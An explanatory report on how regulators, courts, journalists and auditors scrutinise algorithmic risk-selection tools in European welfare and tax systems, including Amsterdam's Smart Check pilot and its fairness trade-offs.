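Data protection authorities have some of the strongest powers in Europe. Under the GDPR they can demand information, enter premises and order an organisation to stop processing data. Equality bodies know more about discrimination but often have less access to software. Article 77 of the EU AI Act should help them. It gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems, and lets them request technical testing if the documents are not enough. The main duties for these systems now start in December 2027, so there will probably be little documentation to request before then.

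Audit offices can examine how an agency uses its tools, but they can usually only recommend changes, as in New York. Courts can order disclosure, as the judge did in the Workday case, but only after someone sues.

Journalists and campaigners use freedom of information laws, and anyone can consult a public register of algorithms if there is one. The Dutch government encourages agencies to list their risk selection tools in its national register. An agency may leave out a tool, or some of its risk indicators, if fraudsters could exploit the details, but the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) says the agency must be able to justify the omission. People can at least use a register to find out which tools to ask about, but agencies write their own entries. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment as an advantage of the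 planned pilot and cited the city's own bias analysis, but the pilot's results did not support this claim.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted its Smart Check model to send fewer welfare applicants to investigators while finding a larger share of the applications with errors. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city first ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a careful way to find false alarms, but it would have revealed less about errors the model missed.

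Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure, original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

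Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. A model generally cannot equalise all these measures if the groups have different error rates. The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

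To reduce the gap, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests of the new version, the gap almost disappeared.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal.

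The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot that November. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project manager would have liked about 12 more months of testing. There was a statistical case for this. Suppose the model had checked 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. But the city had wanted fewer and better investigations, and the model had achieved neither, so there was good reason to stop even without the bias.

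Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to a biased process was also a decision. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. An audit right that covered only software would not apply to the caseworkers.

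The audit also missed a bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them, and that the reweighting had made this worse. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children. Its Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had opposed the project from the start and might have suggested other groups to test. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for migration background could still leave the model unfair to groups such as migrant women.

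### Rotterdam, Sweden, Denmark and France

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to rank all its welfare recipients. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of places for similar systems, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model itself. The journalists calculated each person's score twice, changing only one characteristic, such as gender, to see whether the score changed. Women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch were among those who scored higher.

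The journalists could not test whether these people broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of investigations on privacy grounds. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks found violations in ten of every 100 files, the model's picks would include 15 violations, and the other 85 people would have done nothing wrong. Rotterdam's programmers had written a test for bias, but the city confirmed that it had never used the test. The city had already suspended the model in 2021, saying that other internal assessments had found bias it could not remove.

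In Sweden, journalists prompted a regulator to examine a model that selected parents for benefit checks. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation into the model in November 2024. The data protection authority, IMY, cited the Lighthouse article when it opened a case against the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, in June 2025 (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency then stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, and IMY closed the case (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). However, the agency says in its 2026 report *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* that it is developing and evaluating new profiles for risk selection.

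In Denmark, Amnesty International investigated several welfare fraud models, including one called Really Single, which is meant to predict whether people who claim benefits as single really are. In an account published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Amnesty explains that the model looks for "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns. An auditor would need to know what the authorities compare these patterns with, since an extended family sharing a home may be unusual only by majority standards.

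The French dispute is about which version of a model people may inspect. A coalition of organisations is challenging the risk model of CNAF, the national family benefits fund, before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Défenseur des droits, the national equality body, has also made a submission. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the source code of its current model. La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants, welcomed this in *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) but said that an internal study from 2025 had recognised discriminatory effects. Five days after publishing the code, the fund was still defending its secrecy in court, according to a filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026).

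The new code does not settle the case, because Cnaf used an older model until January 2026. La Quadrature du Net has formally requested the older version, which was in use at the time of the decision it is challenging. If older versions stayed secret, an agency could avoid scrutiny by replacing a model whenever someone asks about it. Cnaf presents the new model as part of an ethical approach that includes a charter and a committee with members from user associations. In January 2026 the claimants expected a hearing that spring, according to Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation in the coalition.

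### The Dutch tax service

The Dutch data protection authority set five conditions for automated risk selection in 2024, then asked the tax service about the tools it was using. The service listed more than 100, the oldest from 1994 or 1995. It did not know when it had started using more than 15% of them.

The authority was most concerned about the basis for the selection rules. For 40% of the tools, staff had based the rules on general experience, and for nearly 15% nobody had recorded a basis. The service had carried out data protection impact assessments for fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested very few for bias.

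The service supplied these answers itself, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noticed that departments seemed to interpret the questions differently. Some described rules written by a panel of experts as "general experience", while others said they had a scientific or legal basis. The service also reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of its tools, but the authority told it to check whether this involvement was meaningful.

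In August 2025 the authority wrote to the responsible minister to raise serious concerns and ask for a plan to test all the tools by 1 December (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). It promised to respond in early 2026, publish its assessment and monitor the work. It also indicated which rules the service could probably justify. Comparing a tax return with figures from an employer or bank would normally be acceptable, but the need to send a return to a specialist team "with specific knowledge" was too vague a reason to justify a rule.

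This kind of supervision covers taxpayers who never learn that a tool selected them. But it took a regulator to discover that the service could not explain many of its rules, some of which it may have applied for decades.

### Trade secrets, privacy and box-ticking

Vendors object that an audit could expose their trade secrets. This is a weak objection to most of the tests described here, because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio or reread 400 rejected applications without seeing any code. An auditor who wants to know why a tool treats two groups differently may need to look inside it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving auditors an interface that lets them run any test they like without seeing the model's internal settings.

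Privacy is a more serious problem, because an audit for discrimination needs sensitive data about people who did not ask for one. Rotterdam refused to release its training data and sent Lighthouse Reports charts instead, but the file turned out to contain real people's records, though without names. Amsterdam handled this better by running Lighthouse Reports' tests on the city's own computers and returning only totals. But the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. A regulator with access to the records could check the figures by repeating a few of the tests.

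Critics also worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a superficial audit to make a tool look fair. Evidence from New York supports this concern. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not show how many applicants were in each group. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. Amsterdam's first test partly counters this argument, since it found bias before the model affected anyone, but the second test gave false reassurance.

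Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and to keep old audits public. This would make missing audits easier to spot, but an employer could still register a poor audit. For a tool like System A, the law could also require an independent auditor to reread a random sample of rejected applications and publish an estimate of how many suitable people the tool had turned away. If the estimate was 500, for example, the employer would have to lower the threshold, change the tool or explain publicly why it had done neither.
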